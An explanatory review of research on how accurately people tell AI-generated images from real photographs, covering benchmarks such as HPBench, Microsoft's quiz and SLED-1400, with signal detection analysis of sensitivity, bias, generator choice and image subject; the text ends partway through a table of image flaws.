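# How well people can tell AI-generated scenes and photographs from real ones

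## How researchers test whether people can spot AI-generated images

An AI-generated image is a picture that a computer program makes, usually from a written description. Since about 2023, the best of these images have looked so much like photographs that viewers mistake each for the other. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025, when somebody posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake in England. The rail operator Network Rail halted trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. Several research groups have measured how well people tell the two kinds of image apart. In the tests that go beyond close-up portraits to other kinds of scene, people without special training have averaged between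 about 50% correct, which is no better than guessing, and about 75%.

Most of the images in these tests come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and having it estimate the noise they added. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise, estimates the noise to remove, subtracts part of it, and repeats, with the prompt guiding each step. Lu, Huang and colleagues note in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) that the previous technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN), worked well only within the narrow kind of picture it had trained on. GANs were very successful with faces, so many early tests of human detection used faces. Diffusion models can attempt any scene a user can describe, which allowed researchers to test people on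 images of streets, kitchens and crowds as well.

In the usual test, participants see one image at a time and answer "real" or "AI-generated". Their accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. This measures how well people can tell the images apart, whereas asking them how photorealistic a picture looks would only collect opinions. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) defines photorealism by accuracy on this test, so the worse people do at sorting a set of images, the more photorealistic the set is.

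Procedures vary between studies. In the 2026 study of intelligence analysts, Kamali and colleagues gave participants unlimited time, let them zoom in, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. They also paired each photograph with an AI-generated image of a similar scene and computed a stricter score that counts a pair only if the participant classifies both images correctly, so guessing yields 25%.

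Many experimenters also hide the proportion of AI-generated images from participants. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) explains that somebody who knows half of 20 images are fake can aim for about ten "fake" answers and use the count to decide doubtful cases.

### HPBench

HPBench, which Lu and colleagues published in 2023, is an early, well-documented test of this kind. They made the AI-generated images with Midjourney V5, a leading commercial generator at the time, in eight subject categories ranging from landscapes and plants to groups of people. They added phrases such as "very detailed" and "8K" to the prompts to make the results look more like photographs. Annotators then removed the pictures that anyone could recognise as fake at first glance. Lu and colleagues defend this filtering on the grounds that, in practice, someone who wants a convincing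 picture generates several and keeps the best. To find real photographs, they searched Google Images and the photo-sharing site 500px with the same prompts. They ended up with 151 AI-generated images and 244 photographs.

Fifty participants, 42 of them in their twenties, each viewed 100 images, with 50 drawn at random from a pool of real images and 50 from a pool of AI-generated ones. Nobody told them about the even split. They had no time limit, and a member of the research team sat with each participant. Anyone who answered "AI-generated" also had to give a reason, usually from a list of eight.

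The participants in HPBench labelled 61.3% of the images correctly, with 66.9% accuracy on the real photographs and 55.8% on the AI-generated images. Individual scores ranged from 40% to 73%. The best participant may have had no special talent, because if 50 people all had a true accuracy of 61%, luck alone would spread their scores on 100 questions from roughly 50% to 72%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 40% score, which suggests that at least one person was relying on misleading signs.

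Participants who had used image generators scored 2.7 percentage points higher than those who had not, but with groups of 27 and 23 people, the gap could easily be due to chance. Other studies found differences in the same direction. *Human vs. AI* (2024) found that participants who reported more experience of viewing and creating AI-generated images tended to detect them better. Among the intelligence analysts, those who rarely used generative AI initially scored 68.4%, compared with 72.4% for those who used it often, but each group had only about ten members and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. If experience does help, the improvement seems to be a few percentage points.

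Lu and colleagues also collected 1,085 questionnaires online, using the same kind of test but without supervising participants or asking for their reasons. Accuracy fell to 49.9%. This is not enough to support their conclusion that people in a fast, noisy setting are completely unable to recognise high-quality AI-generated images. Someone who clicks through 100 questions without looking also scores about 50%, and a single accuracy figure can't distinguish them from someone who tried and failed.

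### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy depends both on how well a person can tell the images apart and on which answer the person favours when unsure. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from perception research that starts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated images that a person labels "AI-generated", and the false alarm rate is the share of real photographs given the same label. In HPBench, the hit rate was 55.8% and the false alarm rate was 33.1%.

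The theory assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of artificiality, strong or weak. AI-generated images give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from both kinds of image vary, and they form two overlapping bell curves. The viewer sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and answers "AI-generated" to everything above it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the viewer's threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. The formulas, as Kamali and colleagues give them, are:

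d' = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The function Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of zero means the person cannot tell the images apart. A positive c means they lean towards "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "AI-generated".

For HPBench, Z(0.558) is 0.146 and Z(0.331) is −0.437, so sensitivity (d') is 0.146 + 0.437, or about 0.58, and bias is −½(0.146 − 0.437), or about +0.15. A d' of 0.58 is weak. A viewer with that sensitivity who saw a photograph and an AI-generated image side by side would correctly pick out the AI-generated one about 66% of the time. These figures come from the pooled answers of all 50 participants. Pooling people who set different thresholds tends to lower d' somewhat, so the typical participant may have been slightly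 better.

The positive c indicates a mild preference for answering "real", which could by itself produce the gap between participants' scores of 66.9% on photographs and 55.8% on AI-generated images, because it raises the first score and lowers the second. Lu and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a superior ability to identify real photographs, gained from a lifetime of seeing them. The preference had almost no effect on overall accuracy, as participants with the same sensitivity and no bias would have scored about 61.4%.

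The intelligence analysts make a useful comparison. Before any training, the analysts in one of the study's two groups were right about 67% of the real photographs, the same as in HPBench, but they caught 78% of the AI-generated images. That puts their d' at about 1.2, twice the HPBench figure, with a c of about −0.17, a slight leaning towards "AI-generated". Somebody who looked only at the real photographs would have concluded that the two groups were equally good. (The images differed too, so the comparison does not show that analysts have better eyes.)

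Bias can also lower a score substantially. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gave the same kind of test to AI models that can read images. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI-generated portraits but recognised only 31.8% of the real ones, because it called most portraits AI-generated. Its two rates average 64%, barely above the score of the people in HPBench, although its d' was about 1.3. The human observers in the same study as Claude had almost no bias, correctly identifying 85.7% of the real portraits and 84.7% of the AI-generated ones.

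### The mix of real and AI-generated images

HPBench used equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, so its overall accuracy is the plain average of the accuracy rates for the two types. Microsoft's Real or Not quiz did not, so its overall accuracy needs more careful interpretation. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from about 12,500 people worldwide who finished the online quiz between 1 and 8 August 2024. Each quiz showed 15 images, one at a time, drawn at random from about 350 real photographs and about 700 images from several diffusion models, plus some GAN faces. The team included both easy and difficult AI-generated images to show people the average output of these systems rather than the most deceptive.

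Players made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% of them right, which Roca and colleagues describe as only slightly better than flipping a coin. Flipping a coin would score about 50% on any mix of images. The pool held about twice as many AI-generated images as photographs, and 193,779 of the images players saw were AI-generated, so a player who answered "AI-generated" every time would have scored about 67%, more than the players' average.

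Roca and colleagues report accuracy on the AI-generated images but not on the real ones. Subtraction gives a rough figure:

| Images | Shown | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 193,779 | 121,735 | 63% |
| Real (derived) | about 93,000 | about 55,000 to 56,000 | about 59 to 60% |
| All | about 287,000 | about 177,000 to 178,000 | 62% |

The paper reports 287,000 judgements, but its 17,340 completed games of 15 images each would give only 260,100. With the smaller total, about three quarters of the images players saw would be AI-generated. If the overall accuracy of 62% still holds, the estimated accuracy on real photographs is still near 60%.

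Players of Microsoft's quiz told real images from AI-generated ones about as well as HPBench participants did. Their hit rate of 0.63 and false alarm rate of about 0.40 give a d' of roughly 0.57, against 0.58 in HPBench. The two groups differed in bias, which was close to zero among Microsoft's players. If the HPBench participants had kept their own two rates but seen Microsoft's mix of images, their accuracy would have dropped from 61% to about 59% with no change in their ability to tell the images apart. Readers therefore cannot compare overall accuracy between tests with different mixes, or correct for the difference when a study reports only that figure.

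The mix matters even more outside the laboratory, where the share of AI-generated images may be far from half. If 100 of the 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated, a viewer with the HPBench rates would catch about 56 of them but also wrongly flag about 298 of the 900 real photographs. Only about 16% of the flagged images would be AI-generated, compared with 63% in HPBench.

This arithmetic assumes that people's hit and false alarm rates stay the same when the share of fakes changes, but they may not. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) tested this with deepfakes, here short videos of people with digitally altered faces. When the share of fakes was cut from 50% to 20%, the hit rate fell from 0.73 to 0.55 and the false alarm rate fell from 0.28 to 0.16. Sensitivity hardly changed, going from 1.29 to 1.19, while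 c rose from about zero to 0.48. Viewers could still tell the videos apart about as well, but they were much less willing to call one fake. Overall accuracy is misleading here because it works out at about 72% with the even split and 78% with rare fakes, although viewers missed a much larger share of the fakes when they were rare.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference in how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones, whether 20% or 80% of the speeches were fabricated. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Josephs and colleagues, who also found no significant change in sensitivity. Josephs and colleagues also told participants the right answer after every video, so participants could notice that fakes were rare, whereas Groh and colleagues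 gave no feedback and did not disclose the proportion. Neither experiment used still images of ordinary scenes, so it is unknown how much the proportion of fakes affects people's answers in tests like HPBench.

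## How the generator and the selection of images change accuracy

Two tests with similar mixes of real and AI-generated images can produce very different scores. In the largest such test, which researchers at Northwestern University ran in 2024, people labelled about three quarters of the images correctly. Participants in a much smaller test from December 2025 labelled 54% correctly. Both the participants and the images differed between the tests. The score can change with the generator researchers use, how many times they run each prompt, which results they keep and which photographs they set beside them.

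### The Northwestern experiment

Kamali and colleagues collected the data for their 2025 paper on photorealism through a public website where anyone could test themselves. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 volunteers made 749,828 judgements. They learned the correct answer after each judgement and could stop at any time, and three quarters judged 16 images or fewer. After the first five images, the researchers limited how long some images stayed on screen.

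The main phase ran until June and used 149 real photographs and 450 AI-generated images. The team collected the photographs first, then tried to produce similar scenes with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, a model that users can download and modify. They made more than 3,000 images and chose 450 that did not look AI-generated at first glance. They also built a process with Stable Diffusion that found the faces and hands in a finished picture and regenerated them.

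Visitors correctly labelled 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the photographs. That gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.35, more than twice the HPBench figure. Among the 15,205 people who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right. If everyone had a true accuracy of 75%, only about 24% would be expected to score that high, so some visitors were probably better than others.

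The averages leave out 68 AI-generated images and four photographs that more than 90% of viewers got right, because the team wanted to study images with some ambiguity. If those 68 images averaged 95%, including them would raise accuracy on AI-generated images from 76% to about 79%. Accuracy on photographs would hardly change.

Feedback probably raised the score. Visitors who learn the right answer each time can learn to spot a generator's typical flaws and correct a habit of favouring one answer. At the start, they called 63% of the images AI-generated, but this bias shrank after a few images. People scrolling through a news feed rarely find out whether they guessed right, so they would have less chance to improve. The effect on the average may be small, since most visitors left before they could learn much.

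### How much it matters to choose the best images

In the second phase, Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of curation, which means choosing the most convincing of the many images a generator produces. They randomly selected 39 of their AI-generated images from across the range of difficulty and ran each image's prompt through the same generator at least 11 more times. They showed visitors all 482 results alongside the same 149 photographs.

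Accuracy varied widely even among images made from the same prompt. Visitors had correctly identified one of the original Stable Diffusion images only 37% of the time. Accuracy on its 12 regenerations ranged from 42% to 83%, with a typical value of 59%.

Across all 39 prompts, the curated image was harder to identify than 84% of the regenerations. It was also harder than the average regeneration of its own prompt in 35 of the 39 cases. For 21 of the prompts, though, at least one regeneration was at least as hard as the curated image, so a person who runs a prompt a dozen times and picks well can often match the researchers' results.

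The average gap in accuracy between a curated image and its regenerations was larger when the curated image was harder to identify. It was 31 percentage points for curated images that visitors had identified correctly 30% to 50% of the time. It fell to 23, 11 and 8 points over the next three accuracy bands, and to 4 points for curated images with an accuracy above 80%.

The 31 points partly reflect chance, so they are not the average effect of curation. An image lands in the hardest band partly because that run of the generator happened to go well, and another run of the same prompt will usually go less well. Some of the 31 points would therefore appear even if the researchers had picked the original images blindly and sorted them by difficulty afterwards. The easiest images include some from runs that went badly, so a new run tends to look better, which hides part of the benefit of curation.

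The averages by generator are a better guide, because they don't depend on sorting the images by difficulty. The gap was about 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly, so the average over all 39 prompts must be between 8 and 19 points. For the whole main set, the gap was probably towards the lower end of that range, since just over half of the 450 images had an accuracy of 80% or more.

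The prompt also affected accuracy. When a curated image was hard to identify, other images from the same prompt tended to be hard too (correlation 0.53). A prompt for a faculty portrait of a blond American woman consistently produced convincing images. A prompt for a family photo of a Persian woman in an astronaut suit with her husband and two toddlers consistently produced images that visitors recognized as AI-generated. Researchers who choose subjects that are easy for the generator therefore make their test harder even before they discard any images.

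### A deliberately difficult test

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) set out to test people on the hardest cases. Pavão took photographs of men and women from a large collection of captioned web images, ran each caption as a prompt in Midjourney v7 several times, and kept the most realistic results. The final set had 120 images, mostly portraits, and 165 people completed 233 rounds of 20 images each.

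Participants were right 54% of the time, with 56% accuracy on photographs and 52% on AI-generated images. This gives a d' of only about 0.2, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. Accuracy on individual images in this set ranged from 26% to 87%.

Both teams curated their images, so curation alone cannot explain why Pavão's participants scored some 20 points lower than the visitors in the Northwestern study. But Kamali and colleagues were also building a catalogue of artifacts, the visible flaws that generators leave behind, so they selected images to represent different kinds of flaw as well as to look realistic. Pavão had no reason to keep a flawed image, and also had a newer version of Midjourney than the V5 and V6 used by the Northwestern team. Without unselected images or an older version for comparison, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the generator and how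 much from the selection.

Portraits and unusually inexperienced participants look like weaker explanations. The Northwestern visitors identified about 73% of the AI-generated portraits they saw. Pavão recruited most participants through personal networks, social media and professional contacts, and suspects that they knew more about AI than the general public.

Accuracy on the real photographs was also much lower than in the Northwestern experiment, at 56% compared with 74%. More convincing fakes can lower this accuracy even if the photographs stay the same. If AI-generated images look only slightly artificial, a viewer who wants to catch half of them has to call images fake when they look only slightly artificial, and many real photographs look that way too. Pavão's photographs may also have looked more artificial than those in the Northwestern experiment.

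### Five generators and 50 images

In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas compared five openly available generators using pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors with no people in them. In April 2025 they showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 photographs and 25 AI-generated images, five from each generator. They had picked the images by hand. Participants had unlimited time and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

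Participants correctly identified as AI-generated 87% of the images from Kolors, 83% from Playground v2, 74% from FLUX.1-schnell, 68% from Playground v2.5 and only 29% from FLUX.1-dev. Both FLUX models come from Black Forest Labs, so the developer is a poor guide to how convincing an image will be.

The paper's abstract gives 63.7% as the accuracy on AI-generated images, but the results section shows that this is the accuracy on all 50 images. On average, participants correctly identified 17 of the 25 AI-generated images (68%) and 14.8 of the 25 photographs (59%). They labelled the photographs AI-generated about 41% of the time, but the five FLUX.1-dev images only 29% of the time.

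Participants were only slightly less confident with FLUX.1-dev than with Kolors (an average of 65 versus 71), although their accuracy was 58 points lower. Confident answers were more likely to be right than hesitant ones for the other four generators, but for FLUX.1-dev accuracy fell as confidence rose, and only about a fifth of the most confident answers were correct.

Participants' less confident answers were right 53% to 60% of the time. Högemann and colleagues also suggest from this that participants underestimated themselves when they felt unsure, but that reads too much into the confidence scale. Someone who enters 0 for "not confident at all" and scores 53%, barely better than guessing, has judged their own ability quite well.

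All 104 people in the survey judged the same 50 images, and some images were far harder than others. As a result, the team calculated that the 5,200 answers carried only as much information as about 197 independent ones. After the first few dozen answers about a picture, further answers mostly confirm how hard that picture is and add little about other pictures from the same generator.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the number by which they must divide the answers to get the equivalent number of independent ones. In this survey, the particular image accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether answers were right, and the particular person for less than 1%. With 104 answers per image and 50 per person, the design effect is:

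1 + (104 − 1) × 0.243 + (50 − 1) × 0.007 ≈ 26.4

Dividing 5,200 by 26.4 gives 197. By the same calculation, the 520 answers about FLUX.1-dev are equivalent to only about 20 independent answers. Accuracy on its five images had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so average accuracy on a large set of similar FLUX.1-dev images could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 51%. After allowing for differences between images, Högemann and colleagues still found that FLUX.1-dev was reliably harder than Kolors, Playground v2 and FLUX.1-schnell. They found no reliable difference between any other pair of generators.

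### Evidence photographs from six generators

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, spread people's answers over many more images. They built SLED-1400, a set of pictures like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They began with 200 real photographs, avoiding polished, professional-looking ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a prompt describing each photograph, and six generators each made one image from every prompt. The team kept every valid image and retried only when an attempt failed to produce one.

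Each of 136 people without forensic training judged ten photographs and ten AI-generated images. They could not zoom in, but they could answer "unsure". They did so 5% of the time, and the team left those answers out of the scores. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, not far from the 61% in HPBench, but this average covers very different results for the six generators. Participants called 35.8% of the photographs AI-generated, which gives these sensitivities:

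| Generator | AI-generated images identified | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 1.84 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 1.32 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 0.43 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 0.33 |

Tan and colleagues describe the results for Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image as indistinguishable from chance. But a hit rate near 50% means guessing only if people also label about half of the real photographs "AI-generated". These participants gave that label to 48.5% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures and only 35.8% of the photographs, a gap of about 13 points. The gap for Flux-2-Max was about 15 points. With roughly 220 answers for each generator, guessing would very rarely produce gaps of that size.

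Participants therefore had only a weak ability to recognise images from the two hardest generators. People with these rates would score about 56% on a test that was half photographs and half Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures.

These low scores came from unselected images. In 2024, the Northwestern team had to sort through thousands of pictures to assemble a set that visitors identified 76% of the time. Participants in SLED-1400 identified about half of the first attempts from three generators. Better generators may not explain the whole difference, because the subjects and viewing conditions also differed. Even so, someone who wants a convincing picture of a damaged parcel may no longer need to generate a dozen and choose the best.

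### Photographs with an AI-generated part

AI can also be used to replace only part of a real photograph, a technique called inpainting. For Microsoft's Real or Not quiz, Roca and colleagues used software to select a random object or area in a photograph. An AI model described what was there, and Stable Diffusion XL generated a replacement from the description, leaving most of the photograph unchanged.

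Players identified fewer than half of these images. They also called roughly 40% of the untouched photographs AI-generated, so they may have been almost unable to tell the two apart. The two diffusion-model images that fooled the most players also drew on an existing picture. Amazon's Titan generator made them from a prompt and an image that guided the composition and style.

Roca and colleagues warn against using their results to rank generators, because they did not choose equally difficult images from each generator. The warning also applies to inpainting, because a small change to the background is easier to miss than a new object in the middle of the picture.

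### Generators released since 2025

Das reports newer figures in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research group Epoch AI. US adults identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. This 17-point drop is consistent with the low scores for the best generators in SLED-1400. Das describes 54% as close to chance, but whether that is right depends on how often the same people call real photographs AI-generated. If they did so as rarely as the participants in SLED-1400, their d' would be about 0.46.

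Images from recently released generators are not always convincing. Qwen-Image-Plus and Hunyuan-Image-3.0 were current models when Tan and colleagues chose them, yet participants identified most of their output as AI-generated. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) also used fairly new images, made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both available in July 2025. Human observers scored about 85% in that study's comparison with Claude.

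*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT Image 2.5, Nano Banana 2, Midjourney V8.2 and FLUX 3 among the generators available on 1 October 2026. All four are newer than the six in SLED-1400, and Tan and colleagues expected new models to change their exact figures within weeks.

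## Whether people, landscapes and objects differ in difficulty

Participants in both HPBench and the Microsoft quiz judged pictures of people more accurately than pictures of landscapes. Both research teams suggested that this is because humans are practised at looking at one another. In another large test, though, close-up faces were the hardest subject. The generator used to make an image often affects accuracy more than the subject does.

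### People compared with other subjects

The HPBench results for seven of the eight categories were:

| Subject | AI-generated images in the pool | Hit rate | False alarm rate (derived) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 10 | 59.7% | 25% | 67.5% |
| Women | 30 | 62.8% | 30% | 66.4% |
| Men | 17 | 57.3% | 29% | 64.3% |
| Animals | 29 | 60.3% | 38% | 61.3% |
| Plants | 13 | 50.3% | 31% | 59.8% |
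| Landscapes | 27 | 57.1% | 44% | 56.5% |
| Objects | 10 | 38.0% | 36% | 50.8% |

The eighth category, which Lu and colleagues label "Record", came out at 62.3%.

Participants caught AI-generated landscapes about as often as AI-generated men. They scored lower on landscapes because they called 44% of the real ones AI-generated, compared with 29% of the real photographs of men. Some of the real landscapes came from 500px, where photographers may share polished, heavily edited work that looks artificial. The same problem may occur with video. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), people tested on 36 clips did worse on natural environments than on film or historical scenes, and often mistook the nature clips for AI.

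With objects, the two rates were almost equal, so participants could hardly tell real from AI-generated. But they saw only ten AI-generated objects in total, and the published percentages imply about 300 answers on them. If the images varied in difficulty as much as those in Högemann and colleagues' survey, the 38% could be off by about 16 points in either direction. By the same calculation, the eight-point gap between images of men and landscapes could easily be due to chance.

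The broader difference between people and other subjects is better supported. Participants correctly classified 66% of the images in the three categories of people and 57% of the images of animals, plants, landscapes and objects, a gap of nine points with a margin of error of about six points.

Microsoft's quiz used a much larger pool of images and found a smaller gap. Roca and colleagues report that players did best with people and worst with natural and urban landscapes. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real* (2025) reports scores of 65% for human faces and 59% for landscapes, while Neowin reports 59% to 61% for natural and urban landscapes. The researchers did not make images from different generators equally difficult, so a gap of this size could depend on which generators supplied which subjects.

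Lu and colleagues think that people are more sensitive to images of humans. Roca and colleagues suggest that people's skill at identifying faces helps them notice abnormalities in them. Neither team tested this, and some of the quiz results count against it. Players identified fewer than half of the GAN faces, but should have done well on them if people are especially good at spotting flaws in faces. The hardest image in the quiz was a real photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6% of players recognised as real.

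A simpler possibility is that generators made more mistakes with people than with trees. Viewers would then need no special skill to do better on images of people.

### Close-up faces

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, found the opposite order. They asked 663 North American adults to judge 96 images, half of them AI-generated, at the pace they would scroll through a news feed. Participants correctly judged 46.6% of the faces, 49.9% of the food, 51.7% of the animals and 54.7% of the landscapes.

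The score for faces is slightly worse than guessing, because participants said a face was AI-generated about seven percentage points more often when it was real than when it was AI-generated.

The choice of generators probably explains much of this. All the AI-generated faces came from GANs, which were at their best with faces. The real faces came from FFHQ, a portrait collection that developers had used to train some of those GANs, so participants were comparing photographs with close imitations of the same kind of photograph. The AI-generated animals, food and landscapes came from a mixture of GANs and early diffusion models.

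Cooke and colleagues report that faces remained harder after they controlled for the type of model. But their set had no faces from diffusion models, so they could only compare GAN faces with GAN pictures of subjects that GANs handled less well. The set also had just 12 landscapes and 10 pictures of food, including real ones.

Cooke and colleagues also argue that faces were hard because people take in a face as a whole but recognise an object by its parts, which makes a flawed detail in a face easier to miss. Two other teams used the special way people see faces to explain why faces were easy. None of the three teams tested its explanation. A study could do so by turning the images upside down, which makes faces much harder to recognise but has less effect on most objects. If face perception explains either result, the gap between faces and other subjects should shrink.

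Faces from newer systems can be just as hard. Kramer, Jones and colleagues found in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that participants could not tell faces made with ChatGPT and DALL-E from photographs, even when the faces were of celebrities. People were right 54% of the time on Pavão's set, which was mostly portraits. But observers in Kim and Kim's study were right about 85% of the time on portraits that also came from fairly recent generators. These two scores are further apart than those for the easiest and hardest subjects in HPBench.

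### Portraits, full bodies and groups

AI-generated close-up faces can be harder to tell from real photographs than landscapes are, and other pictures of people easier, because a portrait has fewer details that the generator could get wrong. Kamali and colleagues point out that portraits tend to have standard poses, blurred backgrounds and little detail. A full-body picture adds hands, clothing and surroundings, and a group picture adds several bodies that have to fit together.

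They sorted the images in the Northwestern experiment into four levels of scene complexity. A posed group is looking at the camera, and a candid group is not posing:

| Scene | AI-generated images identified | Real photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| Full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Accuracy rises from portraits to full-body images, but on AI-generated candid groups, the most complex scenes, it falls to within a percentage point of accuracy on portraits. This only partly supports Kamali and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy rises with complexity. Portraits do stand out among the most difficult images, with 16% of them in the hardest tenth, compared with 3% of the AI-generated posed groups.

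The paper gives most of these averages a margin of error of less than half a point. That is too narrow for comparing types of scene because it is based on the number of answers. When the team calculated the uncertainty from the images instead, the average for all the AI-generated images had a margin of about 1.5 points. The margin for a quarter of those images would be about 3 points, so much of the difference between one level and the next could be due to which pictures were in each group.

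How the team made and selected the images may also have affected the result, in both directions. They combined Stable Diffusion models that other users had tuned for portraits, which would have made the portraits more convincing than the other images. But they found it harder to produce other kinds of picture without obvious flaws, and their averages exclude every image that more than 90% of viewers got right. If most of the excluded images were full-body and group pictures, viewers' true advantage on complex scenes is larger than the table shows.

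The experiment used only images of people, so it cannot show whether they are easier or harder to judge than landscapes or objects. The study by Högemann and colleagues cannot either, because none of its images showed people. Its hit rates for landscapes, buildings and interiors differed far more between generators than hit rates in HPBench did between image subjects.

### War, disasters and other news scenes

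Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, compared everyday scenes with the kinds of events that appear in the news. Their collection, RRDataset, has six "special scenarios": war and conflict, disasters and accidents, political and social events, medicine and public health, culture and religion, and labour and production. They randomly assigned 192 people to judge either these scenarios or everyday scenes, on a 4K screen with no time limit.

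Participants correctly classified 69.2% of the everyday images and 59.5% of the special ones. Almost all of this difference came from the AI-generated images, since participants recognised about 80% of the real photographs in both groups. They identified 58.3% of the AI-generated images in the everyday group and 39.6% in the special group.

Those averages include many images that the team had damaged, some by sending them through social media platforms two to six times and others by printing, scanning or rephotographing them. They also combine a first round of testing with a second, which followed a short practice phase. For undamaged AI-generated images in the first round, the hit rates were higher, at 64.9% for everyday scenes and 46.2% for special scenarios, but the gap between the two was about the same.

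Li and colleagues conclude that people are worse at spotting AI-generated images in sensitive, high-stakes contexts, but they used a different mix of generators for those images than for the everyday ones. They made all the sensitive images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1, both from 2024. The everyday set included images from those two and from much older systems, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two GANs, whose output is often easier to recognise. Participants would therefore probably have done worse on the sensitive set even if its subjects were no harder to judge.

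The real photographs also differed, as those in the special set came from news organisations such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Viewers may tend to trust a picture that looks like press photography. On undamaged images in the first round, the special group had lower sensitivity (d' of about 0.9, compared with 1.3) and a stronger bias towards answering "real" (c of about 0.55, compared with 0.26).

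This leaning casts doubt on another of Li and colleagues' conclusions. When asked which answer they tended to choose when they could not decide, 89% of the special group said "AI-generated", compared with 70% of the everyday group. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of a crisis of trust in images of serious events. But in the test itself, the special group called only about 30% of the images AI-generated, although half of them were, so what participants said they did when unsure is a poor guide to how they answered.

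### Photographs of damage, food and receipts

SLED-1400 avoids two of the problems with these comparisons, because Tan and colleagues used the same six generators for every subject and did not pick the best results. Each of its ten kinds of evidence photograph has 20 real pictures and 120 AI-generated ones. In the table, average accuracy gives equal weight to real and AI-generated images:

| Kind of evidence | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Average accuracy |
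|---|---|---|---|
| Product defects | 64.9% | 27.5% | 69% |
| Car damage | 72.2% | 38.0% | 67% |
| Household damage | 62.8% | 28.6% | 67% |
| Environmental damage | 72.4% | 38.6% | 67% |
| Delivery scenes | 63.1% | 29.3% | 67% |
| Clothing defects | 61.7% | 32.5% | 65% |
| Plant damage | 62.6% | 35.7% | 63% |
| Electronics damage | 56.9% | 31.2% | 63% |
| Spoiled food | 61.0% | 37.0% | 62% |
| Receipts and lists | 70.9% | 51.3% | 60% |

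Receipts were the hardest overall because participants called about half of the real ones AI-generated, although they were good at catching the fakes. With damaged electronics, they made the opposite mistake more often, missing 43% of the AI-generated pictures but calling only 31% of the real ones AI-generated. Across the ten categories, participants generally missed fewer fakes where they mistook more real photographs for AI-generated ones (correlation −0.60). This suggests that the subject of a picture partly affects how suspicious people are, as well as how well they can tell real pictures from AI-generated ones.

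In a dispute, an insurer's employee who judged images by eye would tend to reject honest customers' receipts and accept fabricated pictures of broken phones.

Most differences in average accuracy are too small to rank the categories, given small samples such as the 71 answers on household damage. The false alarm rate for receipts stands out more clearly, although it is also based on a small sample of 20 photographs.

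In SLED-1400, the generator made a much bigger difference than the subject. Hit rates ranged from 57% to 72% across the ten kinds of evidence, but from 48.5% to 93% across the six generators. SLED-1400 has no category for people, so it cannot show whether they would be easier under the same conditions. Its results do cast doubt on whether objects are especially hard. HPBench participants were right about 51% of the real and AI-generated objects combined, but the AI-generated ones were just ten hand-picked images from a 2023 generator. SLED-1400 participants averaged between 60% and 69% on every kind of evidence, and the images there came from newer generators and were not hand-picked.

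## Which cues people use and how much viewing time helps

Viewers often recognise an AI-generated image by a visible flaw, such as a hand with six fingers. Kamali and colleagues sorted these flaws into five kinds while building the image set for the Northwestern experiment. They first based the categories on earlier research, public guides and online discussions, then revised them as visitors' answers and comments came in.

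| Kind of flaw | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Bodies and faces with the wrong parts or proportions | A woman with an abnormally long neck |
| Stylistic | Waxy, glossy or film-like images, or parts that don't match | A woman with waxy skin |
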